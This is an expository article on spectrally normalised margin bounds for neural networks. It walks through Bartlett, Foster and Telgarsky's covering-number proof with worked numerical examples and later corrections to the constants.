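# Spectrally normalised margin bounds for neural networks and graph neural networks

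## Generalisation, margins and the size of a weight matrix

A spectrally normalised margin bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on how much worse a neural network classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Older bounds depend on the number of adjustable weights in the network, whereas this one depends on how far each layer can stretch its input and how decisively the network classifies its training examples. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved the best-known version for ordinary feedforward networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) gave a shorter proof of a similar bound in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, and later researchers adapted the argument to graph neural networks.

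Such bounds are more useful for explaining generalisation than for certifying it. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound above 1 is vacuous, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous for deep networks. Norm-based bounds remain interesting because they relate generalisation to measurable quantities of a trained network.

### The gap, and why counting weights does not explain it

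A classifier takes an input x, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and 50,000 of the pictures are for training. The training error is the share of the m training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The error on new data is the probability that it misclassifies a new example drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, independently of them. This distribution is unknown, so experimenters estimate the probability by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error.

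With 10,000 held-out pictures, the estimate is within about 1.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities. A bound computed from the training data is still worth having because, as Nagarajan (2021) argues in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, the held-out estimate is about as tight as any bound could be but does not explain why the network generalises.

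Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training set, because it requires a classifier fixed before the examples are drawn, and the trained weights depend on those examples. The usual solution is to prove uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to error on new data for every network in some class simultaneously. The result then covers whichever network in the class training produces. The guarantee weakens as the class gets richer, so its strength depends on how we measure richness.

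The obvious measure is the number of weights. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) related the number of training examples a network needs to the number of its weights. In Nagarajan's modern form of the bound, a network with p weights trained on m examples has a generalisation gap of at most order √(p/m). The bound is vacuous once p reaches m, and modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples.

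In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the theory is too pessimistic because training on real data reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. They replaced the labels of the training pictures with random ones and trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, without data augmentation or weight decay. It still reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, while its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, the same architecture reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, without any retuning of the training for random labels.

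For this network √(p/m) is about 5.7, so the parameter-counting bound is vacuous up to its constant. A more refined way of counting parameters would not help, because any bound that depends only on the architecture and m must hold for both runs. Such a bound must be at least 0.90, the gap in the random-label run, which makes it nearly useless for the run with true labels, where the gap was 0.14.

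Counting parameters can also underestimate how flexible a family of functions is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α. With α large enough, these curves can produce every pattern of signs on arbitrarily large sets of points.

Researchers disagree about how much the random-label experiment overturned. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, a much older model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly while generalising reasonably well. Wilson adds that some long-standing frameworks, including PAC-Bayes, could always account for this. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more moderately that bounds based on architecture alone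 are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also use something else, such as margins or norms. That seems right, because explaining the experiment requires a quantity that can differ between two trained networks of identical shape.

A candidate had been available for twenty years. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, studied networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range, and assumed that the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. For a network with L layers and n inputs, the error on new data is then at most the share of training examples that are not "distinctly correct", plus a term of order

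(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

where c is a constant. An example is distinctly correct if the output has the right sign and also lies at least a set distance from zero. The number of units in a layer does not appear at all. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, published the full account.

However, the bound depends strongly on depth. With five layers the exponent is 15, so cA = 2 gives a factor of 32,768. Zhang and colleagues also note that the result does not cover networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The bounds of 2017 still use small weights and distinctly correct answers, as Bartlett did, but measure both differently.

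### Margins and why they need normalising

The margin of an example (x, y), where y is the correct class, is the score for that class minus the highest score for any other class:

margin = f(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of f(x)_j.

The margin is positive when the network classifies an example correctly, negative when it misclassifies it, and large when the decision is clear-cut. A margin bound uses a threshold γ > 0. The margin error at γ is the share of examples whose margin is at most γ, so it includes correctly classified examples with small margins.

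The ramp loss is a continuous version of the margin error, which makes it easier to use in proofs. It equals 1 for a negative margin, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and stays at 0 beyond. Its average lies between the ordinary error and the margin error. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) shows that changing every score by at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε, and so changes the ramp loss by at most 2ε/γ. This is why margin bounds have γ in the denominator.

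In this example, a network gives each of two pictures a score for each of three classes, and we list the correct class's score first. We then multiply every weight in the last layer by 10.

| Picture | Scores | Margin | Ramp loss at γ = 1 | Margin error at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8, 1.1, 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, last layer × 10 | 20, 15, −10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
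| B, last layer × 10 | 8, 11, 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The network still gets A right and B wrong, as it would for any positive factor, but the margin error has dropped from 100% to 50% without the network having learned anything. Nagarajan uses this to argue against any bound based on raw margins. If the second term of such a bound were a fixed quantity divided by γ, the bound would be false, because one could multiply the last layer by a huge number, raise γ by the same factor, and "prove" perfect generalisation for a network that merely memorised its data.

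The remedy is to divide the margin by a measure of the weights that grows at the same rate. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both the margin and any norm of that layer by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues found that normalisation also matters in practice, because raw margins look much alike for networks trained on true labels and on random labels, and only normalised margins separate the two. The next step is to choose the norm.

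### Three norms of one matrix

Take the weight matrix

W = [3 0; 4 5],

with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends a vector (a, b) to (3a, 4a + 5b).

The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. Here WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so ‖W‖ = √45 ≈ 6.71. W stretches the vector (1, 1) by this factor, sending it to (3, 9) and increasing its length from √2 to √90.

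The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries taken as a single vector, which here is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07.

The (2,1) norm adds up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's columns. The bound applies it to the transpose of W, so it adds up the lengths of W's rows, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) make explicit in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Here the rows have lengths 3 and √41, and the sum is about 9.40. Forgetting to transpose, which is an easy mistake to make in code, would give 5 + 5 = 10.

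The three values are close together because the matrix is tiny. For the identity matrix with h rows, which stretches nothing, the spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is √h and the (2,1) norm is h. At a width of 1,000 these are 1, about 32 and 1,000. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has the same value for all three. The ratio of either larger norm to the spectral norm therefore shows roughly how widely a layer spreads its action across directions. Through these ratios, the bound will still depend indirectly on the network's width.

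### From one layer to the whole network

A ReLU network with L layers multiplies the input by W_1, applies the ReLU to each coordinate, multiplies by W_2, and so on up to W_L. Feed it two inputs x and x′. After the first matrix the results lie at most ‖W_1‖ · ‖x − x′‖ apart, by the definition of the spectral norm. The ReLU cannot push them further apart, because max(a, 0) and max(b, 0) never differ by more than a and b do. The second matrix multiplies the distance by at most ‖W_2‖, and the argument repeats. At the output,

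‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. A larger normalised margin therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same under larger changes to the input. The difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times the change in the whole vector of scores. If the product of the norms is 10 and an input has a margin of 0.5, no change to that input shorter than 0.5/(10√2) ≈ 0.035 can alter the prediction.

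The product can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Let W_1 double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let W_2 do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But the two matrices undo each other, so the network only applies a ReLU and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The overestimate can multiply across layers. Ten layers of norm 2 give a product of 1,024, regardless of the network's true Lipschitz constant. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) still lists this product among the weaknesses of most norm-based bounds.

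### Measuring the richness of a class

Uniform convergence applies to a class of networks, so using it to get a guarantee from one network's small Lipschitz constant requires sorting networks into nested classes, say those with complexity at most 1, at most 2, at most 4 and so on. One then proves a guarantee for each class and splits the permitted probability of failure among the classes. A trained network gets the guarantee of the smallest class that contains it. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this method as part of the classical theory, and complain that many recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the low norm of an individual network without a theorem to support them. Margin bounds do supply a theorem, though their values may be too large to explain anything.

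There are several tools for measuring how rich each class is. Rademacher complexity is the one closest to the random-label experiment. Attach to each training example a random sign ε_i, plus or minus 1 with equal probability, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those signs, and average over the draws:

average over ε of the maximum over f of (1/m) Σ ε_i f(x_i).

A class containing a single function has Rademacher complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1, which is why Zhang and colleagues expected a useless value of about 1 for an unrestricted network. In the version of the bound that Bartlett and colleagues use, the error on new data is at most the average ramp loss in training, plus twice the Rademacher complexity of the class of ramp losses, plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For m =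 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is only about 0.02, so the bound's usefulness depends on the complexity term.

Covering numbers offer a way to compute that complexity. The covering number of a set at distance ε is the smallest number of points such that every member of the set lies within ε of one of them. Five points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at distance 0.1. For p such coordinates, with distance measured by the worst coordinate, one needs 5^p points, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to p, so this again amounts to counting parameters. Limiting a suitable norm allows a much smaller cover, because an average of a few simple matrices comes close to any matrix in the class, and the number of such averages depends only weakly on the dimension. A small cover implies a small Rademacher complexity, because K functions with values between −1 and 1 can match random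 signs only to about √(2 ln K / m), and every other function in the class lies close to one of them.

PAC-Bayes avoids covers by adding noise. We fix a probability distribution over weights, the prior, before seeing the data. After training, we add a random perturbation to the learned weights, which gives a second distribution. The gap of this randomised network is at most of order √(KL/m), up to a logarithmic term, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution lies from the prior. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the prior is centred at zero, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². More noise therefore makes the bound smaller, but it also disturbs the outputs. The margin γ determines how much disturbance is tolerable. If the noise usually moves every score by less than γ/4, Neyshabur and colleagues can transfer the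 guarantee to the network without noise, with the margin error in place of the training error. The product of spectral norms enters through the bound on how far a given amount of noise can move the scores.

### The general form of the bound

Both proofs arrive at a statement of the same shape. With high probability over the draw of the training examples, and for all networks of the given architecture at once, the error on new data is at most the training margin error at γ, plus a term of the order of

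(length of the inputs × product of the spectral norms × correction factor) / (γ × √m),

leaving aside logarithmic factors and a small allowance for the probability of failure. The correction factor combines, over the layers, the ratio of a larger norm to the spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues use the (2,1) norm there, and their product of spectral norms times this factor is the spectral complexity R. Neyshabur and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, with extra factors for depth and width.

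*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the ratio as a bridge between two spaces, since the margin is a property of the outputs and the complexity is a property of the weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the bound doesn't change if γ is also multiplied by 10. For a fixed network, the threshold γ can be chosen freely. A larger γ shrinks the second term but counts more training examples as margin errors, so the best choice is the γ that minimises the sum of the two terms.

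## Deriving the bound by covering the network layer by layer

Bartlett and colleagues replace the infinite class of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the training examples as some member of the list, and count the members. They build the list one layer at a time. The product of the spectral norms appears because later layers can magnify a small error made in an earlier one.

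### The theorem

Take a network with L layers and no bias terms that computes

f(x) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} … σ_1(W_1 x) …)).

Each σ_i is a fixed nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant ρ_i and σ_i(0) = 0. The ReLU has ρ_i = 1, as does max-pooling over non-overlapping regions, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of an image. If each value belongs to as many as nine regions, the constant rises to √9 = 3. Tanh satisfies both conditions, but the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−a)) does not satisfy σ_i(0) = 0, because it equals ½ at zero.

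The spectral complexity of the network is

R = [ρ_1‖W_1‖ · … · ρ_L‖W_L‖] · [Σ_i (‖W_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_(2,1) / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2),

where the M_i are reference matrices, explained below. Draw m training examples independently from one distribution and write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X. Theorem 1.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold γ > 0 and every network of the given architecture satisfy

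error on new data ≤ training margin error at γ + Õ( ‖X‖_F · R · ln h / (γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ).

Here h is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, including the input dimension and the number of classes, and Õ omits a constant and further logarithmic factors. If every input has norm at most B, then ‖X‖_F ≤ B√m, and the main term is at most B · R · ln h / (γ√m).

The original paper writes ‖·‖_2 for the Frobenius norm and ‖·‖_σ for the spectral norm, but Telgarsky, one of its authors, uses ‖·‖_2 for the spectral norm of the weights in the online *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. Confusing the two norms matters most for the data X. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1, the spectral norm of X is 1 and its Frobenius norm is about 32, so using the spectral norm by mistake would make the bound about 32 times too small.

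The reference matrices M_i can be any matrices chosen before seeing the training data, including the random weights from which training starts. Bartlett and colleagues set them to zero for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The identity I is a better choice for residual networks, because each layer adds a correction to its input and so has a matrix close to I. Suppose that such a layer has width 1,000 and W_i = I + E_i, where E_iᵀ has (2,1) norm 10 and ‖W_i‖ is about 1. The identity has (2,1) norm 1,000, so changing M_i from 0 to I reduces the ratio in the sum from about 1,000 to about 10. If all layers are alike, R falls by a factor of about 100. The product of the spectral norms does not change, because M_i appears only in the numerator of the ratio.

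### From the margin to Rademacher complexity

The first step, Lemma 3.1 in the paper, is the Rademacher bound from the previous section, for a fixed γ and a fixed class of networks. Let Δ be the largest amount, over the class, by which the expected ramp loss exceeds the average ramp loss on the training examples. We need an upper limit on Δ because the error on new data is at most the expected ramp loss.

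Yang (2019) writes out the argument in *ECE543 Project Paper*, a self-contained reworking of the proof. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes Δ by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, then gives Δ ≤ (mean of Δ) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

To bound the mean of Δ, we replace the expected loss by the average loss on a second, hypothetical sample of m examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples doesn't change their joint distribution, so we can multiply each difference of losses by a random sign. Bounding the terms from each sample separately then shows that the mean of Δ is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. The Rademacher complexity on the training inputs also changes by at most 1/m when one example changes,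 so we can apply McDiarmid's inequality again, with the other δ/2, to replace the expected complexity by the observed one. Combining these steps gives the bound, whose last term is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Bartlett and colleagues write ln(1/δ) in the lemma, although their proof gives ln(2/δ). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the correction adds about 0.0015 to the bound. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked version of the whole argument in the proof language Lean 4.

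### Covering a single layer

Now consider one layer. Let Z be the matrix of its inputs, with one column per training example and one row per feature, and write z_j for row j, which lists the values of feature j on all m examples. The layer's weight matrix W has at most h rows and h columns, and ‖Wᵀ‖_(2,1) ≤ b. The covering lemma, Lemma 3.2, says that the set of all possible products WZ has a cover at Frobenius distance ε with

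ln(size of the cover) ≤ ⌈b²‖Z‖_F²/ε²⌉ · ln(2h²),

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The proof uses a sampling argument that Pisier published in 1980 and credited to Bernard Maurey, now known as Maurey sparsification. The version below follows the *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. Let E_ij be the matrix that has z_j as its row i and zeros elsewhere. Then

WZ = Σ_ij W_ij E_ij,

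because weight W_ij sends feature j to output i. Rescale these pieces so that all have the same size, by defining the building blocks

U_ij = (b‖Z‖_F / ‖z_j‖) · E_ij

together with their negatives. There are at most 2h² blocks, and each has Frobenius norm b‖Z‖_F. (Features that are zero on every example contribute nothing, and we can leave them out.) In terms of the blocks,

WZ = Σ_ij q_ij · sign(W_ij) · U_ij, with q_ij = |W_ij| · ‖z_j‖ / (b‖Z‖_F).

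The numbers q_ij are nonnegative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of |W_ij| · ‖z_j‖ over j is at most the length of row i of W times ‖Z‖_F. Summing over i gives at most ‖Wᵀ‖_(2,1) · ‖Z‖_F, which is at most b‖Z‖_F. The bound on the (2,1) norm therefore guarantees that the q_ij add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, we split the remaining probability equally between some block and its negative, which cancel in the mean. This gives a probability distribution over the blocks with mean WZ.

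Draw k blocks V_1, …, V_k independently from this distribution and average them. The cross terms vanish by independence, so the expected squared error is

(1/k) · (E‖V_1‖_F² − ‖WZ‖_F²) ≤ b²‖Z‖_F² / k.

At least one draw has error no larger than the expected error. With k = ⌈b²‖Z‖_F²/ε²⌉, some average of k blocks therefore lies within ε of WZ. There are at most (2h²)^k such averages, and the set of them does not depend on W, so it covers every product WZ in the class, which proves the lemma.

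For example, suppose the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so its transpose has (2,1) norm 9.40, and the single input is (1, 1). The exact product is (3, 9), and every block has length 9.40 · √2 ≈ 13.3. A draw returns (13.3, 0) with probability 0.23 and (0, 13.3) with probability 0.68. The remaining probability of 0.10 is split equally between one of these vectors and its negative. The mean of a draw equals the exact product. A single draw is a poor approximation, but the average of 100 draws has a typical error of about 0.9.

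*Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) relates this to randomised matrix multiplication, which approximates a large product by sampling a few of the terms that sum to it. The covering proof is simpler because it only needs a good sample to exist, whereas a numerical method must draw one with high probability.

When ε is large, this bound is much smaller than one based on counting weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and ε equal to a tenth of b‖Z‖_F, we need k = 100 draws, and the logarithm of the cover's size is at most 100 · ln(2,000,000) ≈ 1,451. For the standard cover of a million-dimensional ball at the same relative distance, the logarithm is about 3 million. The standard cover gives the smaller bound when ε is very small, because k grows like 1/ε² while the logarithm for the ball grows only like ln(1/ε). In this example, the two bounds are equal when ε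 is about 1/700 of b‖Z‖_F.

### Passing the cover through the layers

The proof has to use the fact that the function is a composition of L matrices, because the small Lipschitz constant of the whole network would not be enough by itself. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* include a cover for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant on a d-dimensional cube. The logarithm of that cover's size grows exponentially in d, and d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

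Let Z_0 = Xᵀ be the inputs and Z_i = σ_i(W_i Z_{i−1}) the outputs of layer i on all training examples. Assume that ‖W_i‖ ≤ s_i and ‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1) ≤ b_i for every layer. We first cover the possible products W_1 Z_0 at distance ε_1 and apply σ_1 to each point of the cover. For each resulting matrix, we cover its possible products with W_2 at distance ε_2, and we continue in this way to the last layer. The size of the final cover is at most the product of the bounds on the cover sizes at each layer, so its logarithm is at most the sum of the logarithms of those bounds.

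How far is the final cover from the true output? Suppose that Ẑ_{i−1} is the approximation to Z_{i−1}, and that Ŵ_i is the matrix in the next cover that best imitates W_i on Ẑ_{i−1}. Then

‖Z_i − Ẑ_i‖_F ≤ ρ_i ‖W_i Z_{i−1} − Ŵ_i Ẑ_{i−1}‖_F

≤ ρ_i ‖W_i (Z_{i−1} − Ẑ_{i−1})‖_F + ρ_i ‖(W_i − Ŵ_i) Ẑ_{i−1}‖_F

≤ ρ_i s_i ‖Z_{i−1} − Ẑ_{i−1}‖_F + ρ_i ε_i.

The last line uses the spectral norm to limit how much W_i can enlarge the error it receives. Starting from an error of zero at the input and repeating the inequality, we get a final error of at most

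Σ_i ε_i · ρ_i · (product of ρ_j s_j over the later layers j > i).

The spectral norms of the earlier layers matter too. The covering lemma needs the size of the layer's input, and since σ_j(0) = 0, that size is at most ‖X‖_F times the product of ρ_j s_j over the layers before i. So the number of blocks that layer i needs is

k_i = b_i² · ‖X‖_F² · (product of ρ_j² s_j² over j < i) / ε_i², rounded up.

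Neither product includes layer i's own spectral norm, so completing the product over all layers requires dividing by s_i, which gives the ratio b_i/s_i in the correction factor. To allow for reference matrices M_i, we instead cover the products (W_i − M_i)Ẑ_{i−1} and then shift every point by M_i Ẑ_{i−1}, which does not change the size of the cover.

The induction bounds the error after each W_i by the size of the incoming error times the full spectral norm of W_i, even if the error lies in a direction that W_i shrinks. The bound therefore has the same overestimate shown earlier for two layers that undo each other.

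Two details in the published proof need repair, though they affect only constants. One is that the induction requires each Ŵ_i to belong to the class it approximates, because the size limit on Ẑ_i relies on ‖Ŵ_i‖ ≤ s_i. An average of Maurey blocks can violate this. The standard remedy, given in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), is to discard every point of the cover that has no class member within ε and replace each remaining point with a class member within ε of it. By the triangle inequality, the new points cover the class at distance 2ε, and there are no more of them than before. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) quotes the same fact as an inequality between covering numbers with and without the requirement that the cover's points lie in the class. Applying the remedy at every layer means halving ε_i in the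 lemma, which multiplies the logarithm of the cover's size by 4.

Bartlett and colleagues also drop the rounding up when they combine the layers. If b²‖Z‖_F²/ε² is at most 1, the zero matrix alone covers the set, so the logarithm is 0. If it is above 1, rounding up at most doubles it. Together the two repairs multiply the logarithm by at most 8, and the final complexity term by at most √8 ≈ 2.8.

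### Dividing the error among the layers

The distances ε_1, …, ε_L are still free. We want a final error of ε from as small a cover as possible. Let t_i be the part of the final error that comes from layer i, that is, ε_i times ρ_i times the product of ρ_j s_j over the later layers. Write P for the product of ρ_j s_j over all layers and r_i = b_i/s_i. Substituting into the formula for k_i gives

Σ_i k_i = ‖X‖_F² · P² · Σ_i r_i²/t_i², subject to t_1 + … + t_L = ε.

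At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must not help, so the derivative of r_i²/t_i² with respect to t_i must be the same for every layer. The derivative is −2r_i²/t_i³, which means that t_i³ is proportional to r_i² and t_i to r_i^(2/3). This stationary point is the minimum because 1/t² is a convex function. With S = Σ_j r_j^(2/3), the best division is t_i = ε · r_i^(2/3)/S, and the sum becomes

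Σ_i r_i²/t_i² = (S²/ε²) · Σ_i r_i^(2 − 4/3) = S³/ε².

The covering number of the whole network therefore satisfies

ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖_F² · ln(2h²) / ε²) · P² · [Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^(2/3)]³.

This is Theorem 3.3. The Rademacher complexity depends on the square root of ln N, which turns the power 3 into 3/2.

How the permitted error is divided matters when the layers have different ratios b_i/s_i. Suppose a network has ten layers, nine with b_i/s_i = 8 and one with b_i/s_i = 1,000. Then r_i^(2/3) is 4 for each of the nine and 100 for the tenth, so S = 136 and the correction factor is 136^(3/2) ≈ 1,586. The tenth layer receives 74% of the permitted error. Dividing the error equally would give a factor of about 10,003.

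### From the cover to an explicit bound

The Rademacher complexity concerns ramp losses, whereas the cover so far concerns scores. Since the ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the scores, we can treat it as part of the last nonlinearity, with 2/γ as an extra factor in the Lipschitz constant. The ramp losses on the m examples then have a cover with ln N(ε) ≤ C²/ε², where

C = (2/γ) · ‖X‖_F · √(ln(2h²)) · P · S^(3/2).

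A single cover at distance α bounds the Rademacher complexity by α/√m + √2 · C/(α√m). However, C grows like √m because ‖X‖_F does, so even the best α gives a bound that falls only like m^(−1/4).

Dudley's entropy integral does better by using a whole sequence of covers, at distances √m, √m/2, √m/4 and so on. To reach a given vector of losses, start at the coarsest cover and move to the nearest point of the next finer one, again and again, until the remaining distance is below α. A step at distance ε has length of order ε, and the number of different steps is at most N(ε)², so these steps can match random signs only to an amount of order ε · √(ln N(ε)). With ln N(ε) = C²/ε² this product is C at every level. The total is C times the number of levels, and the number of levels grows only logarithmically in m. In exact form,

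Rademacher complexity ≤ 4α/√m + (12/m) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε = 4α/√m + (12C/m) · ln(√m/α),

where the integral runs from α to √m.

Bartlett and colleagues choose α = 1/m, so that the logarithm is (3/2) ln m and the second term is 18C ln m / m. Lemma 3.1 doubles it, and C contributes another factor of 2, which makes 72. For h ≥ 3 we can also replace √(ln(2h²)) by the larger but simpler ln(2h). The result is Lemma A.8. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with ‖W_i‖ ≤ s_i and ‖W_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_(2,1) ≤ b_i satisfies

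error on new data ≤ average ramp loss in training + 8/m + [72 · ‖X‖_F · ln(2h) · ln m / (γm)] · P · [Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^(2/3)]^(3/2) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The constant 72 is larger than necessary. Yang takes α = 1/√m and obtains 48 · √(ln(2h²)) in place of 72 · ln(2h). At h = 1,000 these are about 183 and 547, a factor of three apart. For h of about 430 or more, the gap is larger than the factor of 2.8 from the two repairs, so the lemma holds with its printed constant even after both.

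Computers have also checked proofs of Dudley's integral bound. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes the version with covering numbers, but it leaves covering numbers for common classes of models to future work, so it does not include the layer-by-layer part of the derivation. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved a version for sub-Gaussian processes, with people designing the proofs and AI agents filling in the steps.

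### Making the bound hold for every network

Lemma A.8 requires s_i, b_i and γ to be fixed in advance, but the norms of a trained network are known only after training. The method of nested classes described earlier solves this problem if we divide the possible values into a grid and treat each cell as a class.

The grid values for both the spectral norms and the (2,1) norms are 1/L, 2/L, 3/L and so on. The kth cell in one of these directions gets a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted failure probability δ. Since 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = 1, the failure probabilities of all cells add up to at most δ. The grid for γ uses powers of two.

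The grid has two costs. Each norm must be rounded up, by at most 1/L, and rounding γ costs a factor of at most 2. The small shares also make the last term larger. In Yang's version, for M_i = 0, the bound for all networks and all γ at once is

error on new data ≤ average ramp loss in training + 8/m

+ [144 · ‖X‖_F · ln m · ln(2h) / (γm)] · Π_i ρ_i(‖W_i‖ + 1/L) · [Σ_i ((‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1) + 1/L) / (‖W_i‖ + 1/L))^(2/3)]^(3/2)

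+ (3/√(2m)) · √( ln(2/δ) + ln max(2γ, 1/γ) + 2Σ_i ln(L‖W_i‖ + 2) + 2Σ_i ln(L‖W_iᵀ‖_(2,1) + 2) ).

The spacing 1/L limits how much rounding up increases the product of the spectral norms. If every norm is 1, the product becomes (1 + 1/L)^L, which is always less than e ≈ 2.72. With a grid of whole numbers, it could become 2^L.

The last line is usually small compared with the one above it, but not negligible. For ten layers with spectral norm 2 and (2,1) norm 100, γ = 1, δ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, it is about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for a single cell. With ReLUs, one can reduce it slightly by first making all the spectral norms equal, since multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing another by the same constant changes neither the function nor R. Bartlett and colleagues mention this but do not use it, because the rescaled matrices are harder to compare with a non-zero M_i.

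Yang also corrects a slip in the original union bound, Lemma A.9. The first cell of the original grid for γ contains the thresholds above m/2, but the proof treats it as containing those below 2/m, for which the bound is trivially true, and so never covers the thresholds above m/2. Yang extends the grid to all powers of two, which produces the term ln max(2γ, 1/γ). Yang's version also needs no grid for ‖X‖_F, because the Rademacher complexity in Lemma 3.1 already refers to the observed inputs. The original has 1 + ‖X‖_F where Yang has ‖X‖_F.

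Theorem 1.1 is this result with the constants and most logarithms hidden in Õ. The paper defines Õ in the limit where m, γ, the data norm and the weight norms all tend to infinity, so a numerical bound for a particular network has to come from the explicit version.

### What becomes of width, depth and the number of classes

Bartlett and colleagues stress that the size of the network appears in their bound only inside logarithms, apart from indexing sums and products. Width appears only inside logarithms because of the covering lemma. An older proof by Anthony and Bartlett covers the network node by node and approximates every weight separately, so the logarithm of the cover's size has the number of weights as a factor. The covering lemma instead uses Maurey's argument to approximate the output of a whole matrix, and the matrix's dimensions affect only the number of blocks to choose from.

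The first preprint of the paper used the ℓ1 norm of each weight matrix, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, where the final version uses the (2,1) norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the ℓ1 norm is 12 and the (2,1) norm is 9.40. For a row of h entries of equal size, the ℓ1 norm is √h times the Euclidean length, and when all layers have such rows the whole bound grows by a factor of √h, about 32 at width 1,000. The preprint's covering lemma had a compensating advantage because it depended only on the largest row of Z, but the proof lost this advantage by bounding that row by the Frobenius norm.

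The general form of the lemma allows other norms, but most of them reintroduce an explicit power of the width h. The Frobenius norm, for example, adds a factor of √h to the bound. Yang argues that there is little alternative to the published choice of norms. Dudley's integral uses Euclidean distance, which makes the spectral norm the natural measure of how errors grow, and among the norms that then fit the lemma, the (2,1) norm is the one that removes the power of h.

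The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of classes, for a similar reason. Earlier proofs usually bounded the complexity of each class score separately, which introduced a factor of √K for K classes, about 32 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The cover here applies to the whole matrix of scores at once, and the margin changes by at most twice the change in the score vector, however many classes there are. The number of classes still has an indirect effect, because the last weight matrix has one row per class and its (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of those rows. With K perpendicular rows of equal length, the last layer's ratio is K.

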